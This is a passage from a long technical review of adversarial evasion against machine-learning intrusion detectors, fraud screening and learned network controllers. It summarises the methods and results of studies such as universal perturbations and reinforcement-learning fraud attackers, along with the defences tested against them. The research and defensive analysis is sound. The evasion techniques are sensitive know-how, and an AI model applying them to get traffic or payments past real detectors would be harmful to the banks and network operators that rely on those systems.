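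The 90% false-negative rate shows the failure more clearly than accuracy, which fell to about 65%. Because 62% of the test flows were benign, a program that called everything benign would have scored 62%. In the earlier example of a million flows, where 1,000 are malicious and 1% of benign flows cause false alarms, a detector that missed 90% of attacks would raise 10,090 alerts, of which only 100 would be correct.

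### Could anyone send this traffic?

The experiment altered rows in a table of measurements without sending the corresponding packets. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers could produce these changes by padding or splitting packets, adding traffic and adjusting its timing. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, raise objections that apply to several of the features involved.

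Two of the five freely changeable features describe the replies, which the receiving machine determines. An attacker may be able to influence them by sending different requests, but can't set them at will unless the attacker controls both ends, for instance an infected computer and the server that gives it orders.

Duration is also a problem, because it depends on the gaps between packets. A flow of 11 packets with an average gap of 0.1 seconds lasts one second. The gaps are among the study's 63 fixed features, but its rules let the attacker extend the duration to 1.5 seconds. No real flow of 11 packets could last that long with the same average gap.

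A bound of 4% can also allow a large change. If the longest flow in a dataset lasted two minutes, ε = 0.04 would let the attacker add 4.8 seconds to a flow that originally lasted a fraction of a second. If the largest flow held 100,000 packets, the attacker could add 4,000 packets to a flow of ten. Changes this large might slow the attack or make it detectable by a simple traffic counter.

The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that the network's boundary between benign and malicious traffic is fragile, but much weaker evidence of how often real attacks would get through. More accurate rules would exclude this perturbation but might leave others that work.

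elShehaby and Matrawy also question the attacker's access. An outsider normally cannot see the detector's parameters, its choice of features or its alerts, whereas a thief testing a stolen card learns at once whether the bank approved the payment. They conclude that an intruder with enough control to read the detector's output no longer has much need for a mathematical disguise.

However, they found three approaches in the literature that need less access. In the first, an infected machine adds random padding to its traffic without knowing anything about the detector, but the padding sometimes makes the traffic easier to catch. The second infers the detector's behaviour from side effects such as response times, which vary for many other reasons. The third builds a substitute detector and assumes that its weaknesses are similar to the target's, but the study they examined gave the attacker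 half of the target's training data. Most of these difficulties would be smaller for an insider, or for an attacker with a copy of a commercial detector.

### The 2026 follow-up

*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attack. It is designed to move flows well past the detector's dividing line rather than just across it, so that the same change is more likely to work on similar flows. It then concentrates the change on the features that most influence the detector. Using three features gave the best results.

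The follow-up uses the same feature rules but bounds the combined size of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²), at values from 0.04 to 0.15. For comparison, a change of 0.04 in each of the five free features has a combined size of 0.089. At a bound of 0.09, the new attack and the strongest one from 2025 both produced a false-negative rate of about 72%. The new attack did better at larger bounds, and above 0.13 it lowered the detector's F1 to less than 0.3. If false alarms stayed rare, an F1 that low means the detector caught fewer than about 18% of attacks.

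The weakness also appeared with other datasets and training methods. False-negative rates reached about 78% on UNSW-NB15, another widely used set of network flows, but only about 43% on the older NSL-KDD, even with a bound as high as 0.45. The new attack also outperformed the 2025 one against a larger network and against detectors trained with two other reinforcement learning algorithms.

In another test, the attacker computed the perturbation on one detector and used it on others. Zhang and colleagues describe the performance as "decent" and present it as evidence for black-box attacks. But all the detectors shared a dataset and its features, and elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attack that relies on knowing these should not count as black-box.

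The follow-up also leaves the problem of realistic traffic unsolved, and its procedure may make it worse. It recalculates the dependent features and then scales down the whole change to fit the bound, which can make the features inconsistent again. Suppose the attacker stretches a 10-packet flow from two seconds to five, lowering its rate from 5 packets per second to 2. Halving both changes gives a duration of 3.5 seconds and a rate of 3.5 packets per second, but 10 packets in 3.5 seconds is a rate of about 2.9.

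### Training on disguised inputs

The best-established defence is adversarial training, which shows the detector altered inputs with their correct labels. In its standard form, training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

where f is the detector and L measures its error. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each input, and the outer part adjusts the detector to withstand it. The protection therefore depends on how good the inner search is.

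Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, compared an ordinary neural network, an adversarially trained one and their own design, LARAR, which adds protection for each layer. They used the UNSW-NB15 dataset and let the attacker change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, with no other domain constraints. The attacks included projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack similar to BIM, and a transfer attack, in which the attacker computed the changes on a different model.

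| Accuracy | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

Both defences helped without reducing accuracy on unaltered traffic, but two of every three classifications under PGD were still wrong, which is worse than guessing at random between the two labels.

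These figures may be optimistic. PGD is normally a stronger attack than FGSM, yet both defended networks did slightly better against it, probably because its search was too short. It took ten steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, so it could move a feature by only 0.1 from there, although the limit was 0.3.

LARAR's layer-wise penalty also appears to work in the wrong direction. For each layer, it measures how far the output shifts when the input is disguised, relative to the size of the normal output. Training adds this vulnerability score to the total error, multiplied by 0.3 and by a weight that starts at 1. But training can also adjust the weights, and because the scores are positive, lowering the weights always reduces the total. By the end of training, the two weights had fallen to about −19.3 and −19.1, so a larger shift reduced the total error instead of increasing it.

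With a negative weight, a more vulnerable layer makes the total error smaller, although Nasir and colleagues read the negative weights as stronger protection. The first layer's final vulnerability score of about 0.125 added −0.72 to the error, and a score twice as high would have added −1.44. The scores still fell during training, probably because other parts of the training pushed them down. LARAR's lead of 4.5 points under PGD must also have another source, perhaps the small extra classifiers it attaches to each layer.

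### Stronger attacks in training

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used seven Android malware detectors to test how much the choice of training attack matters. They altered the apps themselves in ways that should preserve their behaviour, which avoids impossible measurements. Over 15 rounds, they trained one set of detectors against a learned attack policy and another against an older method that optimises each app separately. They then ran both attacks on the hardened detectors, with full access to them.

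| Detectors trained against | Success of the learned attack | Success of the older attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against the learned attack gave better average protection even from the older attack. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety, because a policy that is still learning tries many changes, while the older method uses a narrow set. The training also made detectors somewhat less accurate on ordinary apps, with an average F1 of 74.8 in the first month, compared with 80.4 for unhardened detectors.

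The protection largely disappeared when the attacker could use techniques that the defenders had not trained against. In a second experiment, the defenders trained against only half of the available modifications. The learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them.

### Retraining the detector

Routine retraining could also interfere with an attack, because traffic disguised to evade one day's detector may not evade the next day's. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with an attacker who had full knowledge of the model on the first day. They retrained three detectors daily on a mixture of old and new traffic, without adding any disguised flows.

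Their neural network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 75.6% under the FGSM attack. The first retraining raised accuracy against changes based on the old model to 93.8% and cut the false-negative rate from 49% to 12%. A second retraining raised accuracy to 96.6%. A linear classifier went from missing every attack to missing almost none.

Against PGD, however, the neural network's false-negative rate fell from 50% to 10% and then rose to 14% after the second retraining. The protection lasts only while the attacker's copy of the detector is out of date, and an attacker with a current copy would regain the advantage they had on the first day. The results may also overstate the method's benefit, because the dataset contains different attacks on different days, so each retraining could change the detector more than a normal day's traffic would. The transfer results in the 2026 follow-up suggest a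 further risk, since some universal changes work even on detectors with a different design.

Retraining can also undo earlier hardening. In the Android tests, McFadden and colleagues gave hardened detectors 400 new labelled apps a month. A white-box attack then succeeded 19.4% of the time on average over three years, compared with 0.1% when the detectors received no updates. When the updates included disguised apps as well as ordinary ones, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time, and the detectors kept nearly all the benefit of the new labels. None of these attackers adapted to the updates.

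### Training attacker and defender together

In *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025), the attacker and the detector both adapt. The attacker is a reinforcement learning agent that edits packet fields while trying to keep the packet functional, so its changes are closer to real traffic than changes to flow statistics are. It learns from whether the detector misclassifies the edited packet, which an outsider would seldom know.

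The defender is also an agent, and its task is sequential because each action changes the detector it works with next. It chooses between four ways of updating an XGBoost detector: learning from a random sample of new packets, requesting labels for uncertain ones, replaying selected packets, and training on the detector's confident predictions. Its reward rises with accuracy and falls with the amount of data used. The attacker and defender take turns through 120 batches of traffic.

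Rivas and colleagues report that two or three updates of 25 to 30 samples each raised accuracy by 30%. This appears to refer to recovery from an attack already in the data, where accuracy rose from 62–65% to as much as 92%. The next table shows what happened when the attacker retrained against the updated detector. Each row is one of three algorithms for training the attacker, and each cell gives accuracy before and during the attack. The figures for ACI-IoT, a 2023 dataset from a network of household devices, are balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

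| Attacker | CIC-IDS2017, original detector | CIC-IDS2017, updated detector | ACI-IoT, original detector | ACI-IoT, updated detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 97.1% → 64.5% | 91.9% → 78.5% | 97.6% → 68.5% | 86.1% → 68.0% |
| DDPG | 97.5% → 64.3% | 93.7% → 77.6% | 94.6% → 69.7% | 79.6% → 66.2% |
| PPO | 96.3% → 69.4% | 96.1% → 75.9% | 93.5% → 69.5% | 85.9% → 68.4% |

On CIC-IDS2017, the updates raised accuracy under attack by 6 to 14 points. On ACI-IoT, they slightly lowered accuracy under attack with all three attackers, and lowered accuracy before the attack by 8 to 15 points.

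Simple updates worked best. Updating the detector with random samples or labels for uncertain packets produced positive average rewards, while using replay or the detector's own guesses produced negative ones. Rivas and colleagues recommend small random samples for organisations short of time. Someone must still label those packets, and calculating the defender's reward requires an up-to-date measure of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that security staff often identify malicious packets only after an incident, by which time the attacker may have changed method again.

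## What happens when fraudsters adapt to the system that screens them?

Banks, like network defenders, get most of their labels late, and they never learn whether a payment they declined was fraudulent. The fraudster learns within seconds whether a payment was accepted and can adjust the next one.

### What a bank learns, and when

Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), who work at Booking.com, report in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that investigators at online businesses take between a few minutes and a few days to settle a case, while fraud reports from card issuers take days or weeks. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) point out in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* that investigators have time for only a small number of alerts, so most labels come from the slower source. If nobody disputes a payment,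 the bank eventually assumes it was genuine.

When labels arrive late, a bank's measure of its own accuracy is out of date. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the measure is also biased if the arrival of a label depends on the model's decision or on the label itself. Both happen with payments. Suppose a bank declines 160 payments and later finds 20 frauds among those it approved. Its records would look the same whether the declined payments included 80 frauds (a detection rate of 80%) or only 8 (29%).

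One remedy is a control group, a random share of payments that the bank always approves. This gives an unbiased sample, but the bank has to let some fraud through. The sample also contains few examples of fraud. At the 0.17% fraud rate of the European card data described earlier, 10,000 payments would include about 17 frauds.

Genuine customers also change their habits. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, studied payments made in shops with Belgian cards over 92 days in 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a random forest to predict which day a payment came from, and treated the two days as different if it could easily separate them. The days fell into four groups that closely followed the calendar: working days, the end of the week, Sundays and public holidays, and school holidays.

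Lucas and colleagues found that knowing the type of day hardly helped to detect fraud. They measured detection by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A random ranking scores about the fraud rate, and a perfect one scores 1. Adding the type of day raised the average score from 0.199 to 0.204 but lowered the score in two of the five test weeks.

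Tax and colleagues observe that fraudsters gradually do more of what works and less of what fails, and occasionally retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them. A redesign of the payment page, by contrast, changes genuine customers' behaviour at once. A detector that flags anything unusual may therefore raise a burst of false alarms after every redesign and still miss a gang that changes slowly.

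### The approval rule that a reward implies

The payment agent that Vimal and Wadhwa built at Mastercard shows how a reward becomes a decision rule. The main part of its reward is:

| Action | Genuine payment | Fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +α log(amount) | −log(amount) |
| Decline | −α log(amount) | +log(amount) |

Here α is 0.02. The balance bonus, for keeping the rates of missed fraud and wrongful declines low, adds up to 1/8 at each step. Leaving aside that bonus and all later rewards, let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent and L the logarithm of its amount. The expected rewards are then:

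approve: (1 − p)αL − pL

decline: pL − (1 − p)αL

Approving is better when (1 − p)α > p, which means

p < α / (1 + α) = 0.02 / 1.02 ≈ 1.96%

The amount cancels out, so the cut-off is about 2% whether the payment is $10 or $10,000. Using dollars instead of logarithms gives the same cut-off if the bank earns 2% on a genuine payment and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Any fixed cost would make the cut-off depend on the amount. If each fraud also cost $20 to handle, the cut-off would fall to 0.66% for a $10 payment but only to 1.92% for a $1,000 one.

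The cancellation also requires an amount above 1. Smaller amounts have negative logarithms, so for a 50-cent payment the formula as printed rewards the agent for approving fraud and declining genuine customers, which would benefit thieves who test stolen cards with tiny payments.

The trained agent did not follow the 2% rule. On IEEE-CIS, a public set of 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, 2.29% of the payments it approved were frauds. If it had declined every payment with a fraud probability above 1.96%, that share would have been below 1.96%. The balance bonus may be part of the reason. With γ at 0.99, expected future bonuses can add up to about 12, while the difference in reward between approving and declining a genuine $100 payment is about 0.18. The network has to learn that small difference among much larger numbers.

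The paper's dollar totals show what this costs if, as the paper assumes, there is a 2% cut and a full loss on fraud. The second agent in the table used an older reward of 1 for decisions on fraudulent payments and 0.1 for decisions on genuine ones.

| System, IEEE-CIS test payments | F1 | Income from genuine payments | Fraud approved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard agent | 41% | $309,740 | $481,757 | −$172,017 |
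| Agent with the older reward | 31% | $283,066 | $323,505 | −$40,439 |
| XGBoost | 49% | $307,792 | $385,909 | −$78,117 |

All eight systems would have lost money on this dataset, so a bank that declined every payment would have done better. The system with the lowest F1 lost the least because it declined the most payments. Vimal and Wadhwa set XGBoost's threshold to maximise F1, so it might have done better with a threshold chosen for profit. On the European card data, where fraud is much rarer, all eight systems made money. The Mastercard agent made the most, $86,787, narrowly ahead of a random forest with $86,234.

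The experiment also used information that no bank has. The reward for declining a payment and the running rate of wrongful declines in the agent's state both depend on whether the payment was fraudulent, and the agent received both immediately. A bank could set the reward for declining to zero, which would leave the cut-off at 1.96%, but the agent would then learn only from payments it approved. Vimal and Wadhwa left missing labels, late labels and changing fraud patterns to later work.

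### When the probability estimates drift

With a cut-off near 2%, an error of one or two percentage points can reverse a decision. Suppose a system correctly estimates a 1% chance of fraud for one type of payment. On 1,000 such payments of $100, the bank earns $1,980 from the genuine ones and loses $1,000 to fraud. A gang then discovers that the system approves these payments, and the true probability of fraud rises to 4%. The system still estimates 1% and approves them all, so the bank now makes a net loss of $2,080 on every 1,000 payments.

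Estimates of fraud risk can also become too high. In the online payments that Ozechi studied, the fraud rate fell from 4.32% in one block to 3.13% two blocks later. If frauds looked the same as before, a payment with a 2.5% chance of being fraudulent in the first block would have a 1.8% chance in the later one. A system that kept its old estimates would decline customers it should have approved.

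Banks can calibrate a model by adjusting its scores on recent data until they match observed fraud rates. Tax and colleagues warn that the scores stay calibrated only while new payments resemble that data, and they list calibration against adapting fraudsters as an open problem.

Drift also weakens a common way of monitoring a model before labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on monitoring risk decisions, discusses a method that estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. In the example above, the method would predict 10 frauds among the 1,000 approved payments, when there were 40. The method relies on the calibration that drift has damaged, so the bank would not discover the problem until cardholders complained.

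### Checking payments that look safe

A bank that acts only on its current estimates learns little about the cases where they are wrong. Contextual bandits, mentioned earlier, address this problem. Such a program observes the features of a case, chooses an action and receives the result of that action only (Bouneffouf and Rish, 2019, *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits*). It has to balance exploitation, choosing what looks best now, against exploration, trying something else to learn from it.

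Approval decisions only partly fit this scheme. If the bank approves a payment that proves genuine, it also learns that declining it would have been a mistake, but if it declines a payment, it doesn't learn whether the payment was genuine. Tax and colleagues therefore suggest exploring by approving doubtful payments where the expected loss is small or the model is most uncertain. To correct for the uneven sample, a bank that approves one in twenty payments of a risky type can count each approved payment twenty times in training. This removes bias but adds noise, because a single fraud then counts as twenty.

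Soemers, Brys and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, applied a bandit to the related decision of which payments investigators should check. Banks usually send investigators the payments with the highest expected loss. If fraudsters find a type of payment that scores as safe, investigators never see it, so the nightly retraining has no early labels to correct the mistake.

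The program uses a decision tree to sort payments into groups with similar expected losses. It keeps a large set of prediction models, updates each with a random half of the investigators' findings, and uses a randomly chosen model to select each payment. When there is plenty of evidence, the models' predictions agree and the program picks the most suspicious group. Predictions vary more for groups with little evidence, so the program still occasionally checks groups that most of the models rate as safe.

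Soemers and colleagues tested the bandit on the European card data, with one investigation every 800 seconds, or about 200 over the two days. The best version found fraud in 72% of the payments it selected, compared with 46% for a random forest and 38% for XGBoost. The methods performed similarly at first, but the bandit did better later.

Exploration may explain only part of this lead, because the bandit also learned from every investigation, while the random forest and XGBoost never updated during the test. Soemers and colleagues did not test a version of the bandit that updated just as often but always chose the most suspicious payment, which would have separated the effect of exploration from that of updating.

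The researchers also built a simulation in which fraudsters adapt. Whenever a system caught a fraudster, the simulator banned the card and created a new fraudster, while those who escaped carried on. Over time, this selected for fraud that the system missed. They recorded the resulting payments and replayed them to every method. The next table shows the share of investigated payments that were fraudulent.

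| Fraudsters selected against | XGBoost | Random forest | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 18.4% | 12.0% | 54.8% |
| XGBoost | 2.8% | 2.5% | 23.8% |
| Random forest | 11.4% | 4.9% | 48.1% |
| Bandit | 4.9% | 3.7% | 35.1% |

Selection reduced the success of every method, including the bandit. Fraud that had survived XGBoost was also harder for the other two methods to find, so a bank could not have escaped the problem by switching models. These fraudsters did not plan or learn, so a gang that studied the bandit's choices might do more damage.

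### A test that leaves out the delay

Much of this research uses the European card data, which is poorly suited to testing adaptation. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, ran 15 programs that learn continuously on six real datasets, delaying the labels by up to 1% of each dataset's length. A drift detector found only one change in the card data, possibly a false alarm, and the delay barely affected any program's score. On a dataset of forest types, where the detector found 45 changes, the delay cut several programs' scores by more than half.

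The card data covers only 48 hours, so a delay of 1% is about half an hour. A realistic delay of a week would be longer than the whole dataset. The flat scores therefore don't measure how well a bank's system copes with late labels, and the bandit's lead on the same data is weak evidence that it can follow real changes in fraud.

On the datasets where delay did harm, the programs could often recover by judging waiting cases again once newer labels had improved the model. A bank cannot take back an approval after a second judgement, but it could block the card or send the case to an investigator. Awad and Sengar also tested oversampling, which creates or repeats examples of the rare class. On real data, oversampling added a detectable benefit to these second judgements for only one of nine pairs of programs.

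Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed handling delay differently, by training one model on the investigators' few recent labels and another on the many labels that arrive later. This keeps the older labels from outweighing the newer ones. Neither model learns from declined payments.

### A fraudster that learns from each attempt

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker and test how well screening withstands a fraudster who adapts. The attacker proposes a payment and receives a reward of 1 if the system accepts it and 0 if not. It does not see the detector's parameters or training data. Each attempt uses up a chance, just as a real thief loses a card when the bank blocks it, so the researchers counted successes from the first attempt onwards.

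The study divides the features of a payment into three groups: those the attacker controls, such as the amount; those the attacker knows but cannot change, such as fixed card details; and those hidden from the attacker, such as the past spending that the bank uses to judge what is normal for a customer. Many earlier experiments ignored these limits. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cut the share of frauds that a simple model caught from 92% to 56%, but they altered nearly every feature, including 28 anonymised mixtures of the original measurements that no thief could set directly.

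Lunghi and colleagues used simulated payments, the European card data and artificial clusters of points. One screening system used a random forest and the other a neural network, and both also had a rule that rejected extreme values. The learning attacker was compared with a simpler one that imitated genuine payments and, unlike the learning attacker, needed a sample of them. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

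| Data and detector | Features the attacker could not set | Learning attacker, first 300 attempts | Learning attacker, 4,000 attempts | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | None | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, random forest | Customer and terminal histories, hidden | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | None | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, neural network | Customer and terminal histories, hidden | 80% | 97% | 33% |
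| European cards, random forest | Three quarters, mostly hidden | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| European cards, neural network | Three quarters, mostly hidden | 88% | 96% | 26% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown how differently the detectors held up under attack. On the simulated payments, the random forest caught 82% of normal frauds and the neural network 81%. But when the attacker could not see or change the histories, 28% of attempts got past the forest and 97% got past the network. The network was also easier to evade on the artificial data. When three quarters of the features were out of the attacker's control, success rates on the easy, medium and hard versions were 3%, 7% and 61% against the forest, and 96%, 88% and 87% against the network.

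However, models built from decision trees are not always safer, and one that withstands one attack may fail under another. In *FraudBench* (2026), Zeng, Bi and colleagues tested one such model, XGBoost, on the European card data. It kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under one attack that uses only the model's outputs, but scored 0.002 under another. The second attack searches for any change that flips the decision, so it may have made larger changes.

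Several simplifications in FRAUD-RLA favour the attacker. The attacker learned the result of each attempt immediately and could try without limit, and the detector never updated during 4,000 attempts. Each attempt was also independent of the others, whereas a burst of real attempts at one shop would change that shop's recent history and might raise an alarm. The study left out categorical features such as card type, which an attacker cannot adjust by small amounts.

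Other choices make it hard to tell whether a bank would get better or worse results than these figures. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the payments were fraudulent. On the simulated payments, the random forest's reported scores imply false alarms on about 4% of genuine customers. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, only about 3% of its alerts would be correct. A bank would have to make it less strict, and more attacks would then get through.

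The extra rule was probably stricter than a bank would accept. It rejected a payment if any feature fell among the most extreme 10% of training values. With 30 independent features, such a rule would reject about 96% of all payments, including genuine ones. The experiment shows that an attacker can learn from limited feedback, but not how often the attack would succeed against a bank. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is not ready for use on a real system.

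### Which defences have helped?

Zeng and colleagues measured defences while limiting what the attacker could change. Using a dataset of loans in which the model predicts default, they first showed that discarding invalid records after an attack can make a vulnerable model look safe. A valid loan record must have an instalment that matches its amount, interest rate and term. When the attack ignored this rule and the researchers discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful changes remained. When the attack followed the rule from the start and altered only fields the borrower controls, 2,832.3 succeeded.

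The IEEE-CIS payments gave the opposite result. Attacks that kept the records valid succeeded 93.7 times on average, but only 4.3 times when the attacker could alter only fields that a fraudster might control. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the loan model's reliance on information that borrowers supply, whereas the payment model relied more on data held by the institution. Lunghi and colleagues are studying a defence that trains a detector to prioritise features that fraudsters cannot see or set.

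The next table gives a neural network's PR-AUC before and during the restricted attack. Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the nearest permitted value.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Loan defaults | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
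| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets, most of all on the loans, where it restored the score to its level before the attack. Clipping never helped and twice made the results worse, perhaps because it removes unusual values that are signs of fraud. On the European card data, where realistic limits could not be set because the features were anonymised, adversarial training did not help (0.580, compared with 0.598 without it), though the results varied widely between runs.

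Zeng and colleagues also tried an ensemble, which averages the predictions of three models. It scored 0.794 on the European card data but only 0.030, 0.108 and 0.093 on the other three datasets, so combining models is not reliable protection.

The tests that showed gains from adversarial training used the same kind of attack that the network had trained on. The Android detectors described earlier lost most of their protection when attackers used other techniques, and the same could happen here. The data splits were also random, so the experiment does not show whether the protection lasts as customers and fraudsters change.

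### Looking for groups instead of single payments

A fraudster can disguise one payment more easily than the connections between hundreds of accounts. Investigators look for accounts that share an internet address or an email address, and graph-based detectors automate the search by treating accounts as points and shared details as links. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) uses such links to strengthen signals that mean little on their own, such as the use of a promotion or a device whose identity is hidden. If 10% of ordinary accounts use a promotion, one account using it is not suspicious. Ten linked accounts would be very unlikely to all use it if they acted independently, although a family or an office might also share a connection.

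The method needs no labels, so delays in labelling do not slow it down. In one of the paper's two case studies, it identified abuse with high precision even though only about 10% of the labels were available. The paper argues that even fraudsters who knew exactly how the method worked could evade it only by operating on a smaller scale or by paying more to spread out the accounts through which they collect the money. That argument would weaken if separate accounts, devices and payout routes became cheap.

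## Do learned network controllers fail where simpler ones succeed?

Network controllers, unlike payment screening systems, change the conditions they measure next. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) tested learned controllers for congestion control, adaptive video streaming and load balancing. Engineers already had simpler, hand-written rules for all three.

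### Three jobs for a controller

Congestion control sets a sender's window, which is the amount of data it may have in transit. The sender cannot measure the queues along the path directly, so it has to infer them. Cubic, a widely used hand-written controller, enlarges the window until the network drops packets, then cuts it. Vegas slows down when packet delays rise, and BBR sets its sending rate from estimates of the link's capacity and shortest round-trip time. A learned controller instead feeds such measurements to a neural network, which returns a change in the window. Sage uses 69 measurements and learned its policy from recordings of hand-written controllers. Orca keeps Cubic running and uses a neural network to adjust the window at intervals. Canopy is similar, but its training includes mathematical checks on the policy's behaviour.

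In adaptive video streaming, a player downloads a video in short chunks and chooses the quality of each. Higher-quality chunks take longer to download, and playback stalls if the buffer of downloaded video runs out. A hand-written rule might choose the quality based on the buffer level or recent download speeds. Pensieve replaces the rule with a neural network that receives the last eight buffer levels, speeds and download times and picks one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. Its reward rises with the bitrate and falls with stalls and abrupt changes in quality.

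A load balancer assigns incoming jobs to servers. One simple rule sends each job to the server that should finish it soonest. Hè and colleagues tested a learned balancer called Park, which receives the size of the new job and an estimate of the work waiting at each of ten servers. Its reward falls as unfinished jobs accumulate.

### How one error leads to the next

A controller's error, unlike a detector's, affects later decisions. For example, a video player might have 8 seconds of video in its buffer and a 2 megabit per second (Mbps) connection. If it requests a four-second chunk encoded at 4.3 Mbps, the download takes 8.6 seconds, so playback stalls and the next decision starts with only 4 seconds in the buffer. At 1.2 Mbps, the download would take 2.4 seconds and leave 9.6 seconds in the buffer.

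An early disadvantage can also keep a controller from getting the information it needs to recover. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) ran Orca and Cubic together on one link. When Cubic started first and filled a large buffer, Orca never measured the path's true capacity or its round-trip time without a queue, and it got almost no bandwidth. With a smaller buffer, Orca shared the link evenly if it started second but took nearly all of it if it started first.

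Researchers cannot test a controller by replaying old measurements, as they can with a detector, because the recorded delays result from another controller's decisions. To test controllers fairly, they have to run each one on a real, simulated or emulated link, where its own actions produce the measurements.

### False measurements and hostile conditions

A controller can go wrong because its measurements are false or because conditions are difficult. Suppose a packet's round trip takes 20 milliseconds (ms) on an empty path and now takes 30 ms because the packet spends 10 ms in a queue. If a fault or an attacker lowers the recorded minimum round-trip time to 10 ms, the controller calculates a 20 ms queue and slows down unnecessarily. Difficult conditions, such as the bursts of rival traffic described earlier, leave the measurements accurate.

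Accurate measurements can still lead to a false conclusion. If a route change raises the delay on the empty path from 20 ms to 40 ms, a controller that still uses the old minimum counts the extra 20 ms as queueing delay.

Experiments that feed a controller false measurements have the same weakness as attacks that alter a detector's summary numbers, because changing inputs separately can produce impossible combinations. In an example from Hè and colleagues, the inputs to Sage show a fully used link and heavy losses from a full queue, on a link with no congestion. Tests under hostile conditions avoid this problem if the experimenter changes the link itself and measures the result.

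### The CCLab tests

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, tested learned and hand-written congestion controllers against an adversary trained with reinforcement learning. The adversary observes the connection and changes either a measurement or the link's bandwidth at each step. The controllers ran their real code over an emulated link.

The researchers first rewarded the adversary for worsening a combination of throughput and delay. The adversary lengthened the learned controllers' queues, but with BBR and Vegas it mainly reduced throughput, which also shortened their queues. This made the results hard to compare. In the final version, the researchers rewarded the adversary for lowering utilisation (the share of available bandwidth that the sender uses) and penalised it when queuing delay fell below the controller's normal level.

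In the false-measurement test, the adversary altered the minimum round-trip time by up to 5% or up to 50%. The table shows average utilisation on 14 simulated bandwidth patterns that the adversary had not trained on.

| Controller | Normal | Error up to 5% | Error up to 50% | Points lost at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 2.6 |
| Orca (learned) | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% | 7.7 |
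| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% | 10.6 |
| BBR | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% | 14.7 |

The learned controllers lost less. They also lost less on recorded mobile connections, where an error of up to 50% lowered the results of the learned controllers Canopy and Orca by 1.1 and 4.3 points, and those of BBR and Vegas by 7.0 and 11.5. Chen and colleagues present this test as a way to diagnose how much each controller depends on one measurement, since a real attacker would have to break into the software that takes that measurement.

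The comparison covers only controllers that use the minimum round-trip time. Cubic responds to lost packets instead, so this false signal would not affect it. Canopy's long queue may also partly explain its small loss. Canopy's normal queuing delay was 19 ms, compared with 3 to 6 ms for the others, and waiting packets keep a link busy when the sender briefly slows down.

In the hostile-conditions test, the adversary could set the bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps. Without restrictions, it jumped between the two extremes, so the researchers limited the average change per step to 48 Mbps, about half the full range. They trained one adversary against each of six controllers, kept the most damaging bandwidth pattern from each, and ran every controller on all six patterns. They compared the results with those from random patterns that obeyed the same limit.

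| Controller | Random patterns | Pattern designed against it | Worst of the six patterns | Largest loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 12.1 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 18.4 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 18.8 |
| LP | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 29.6 |

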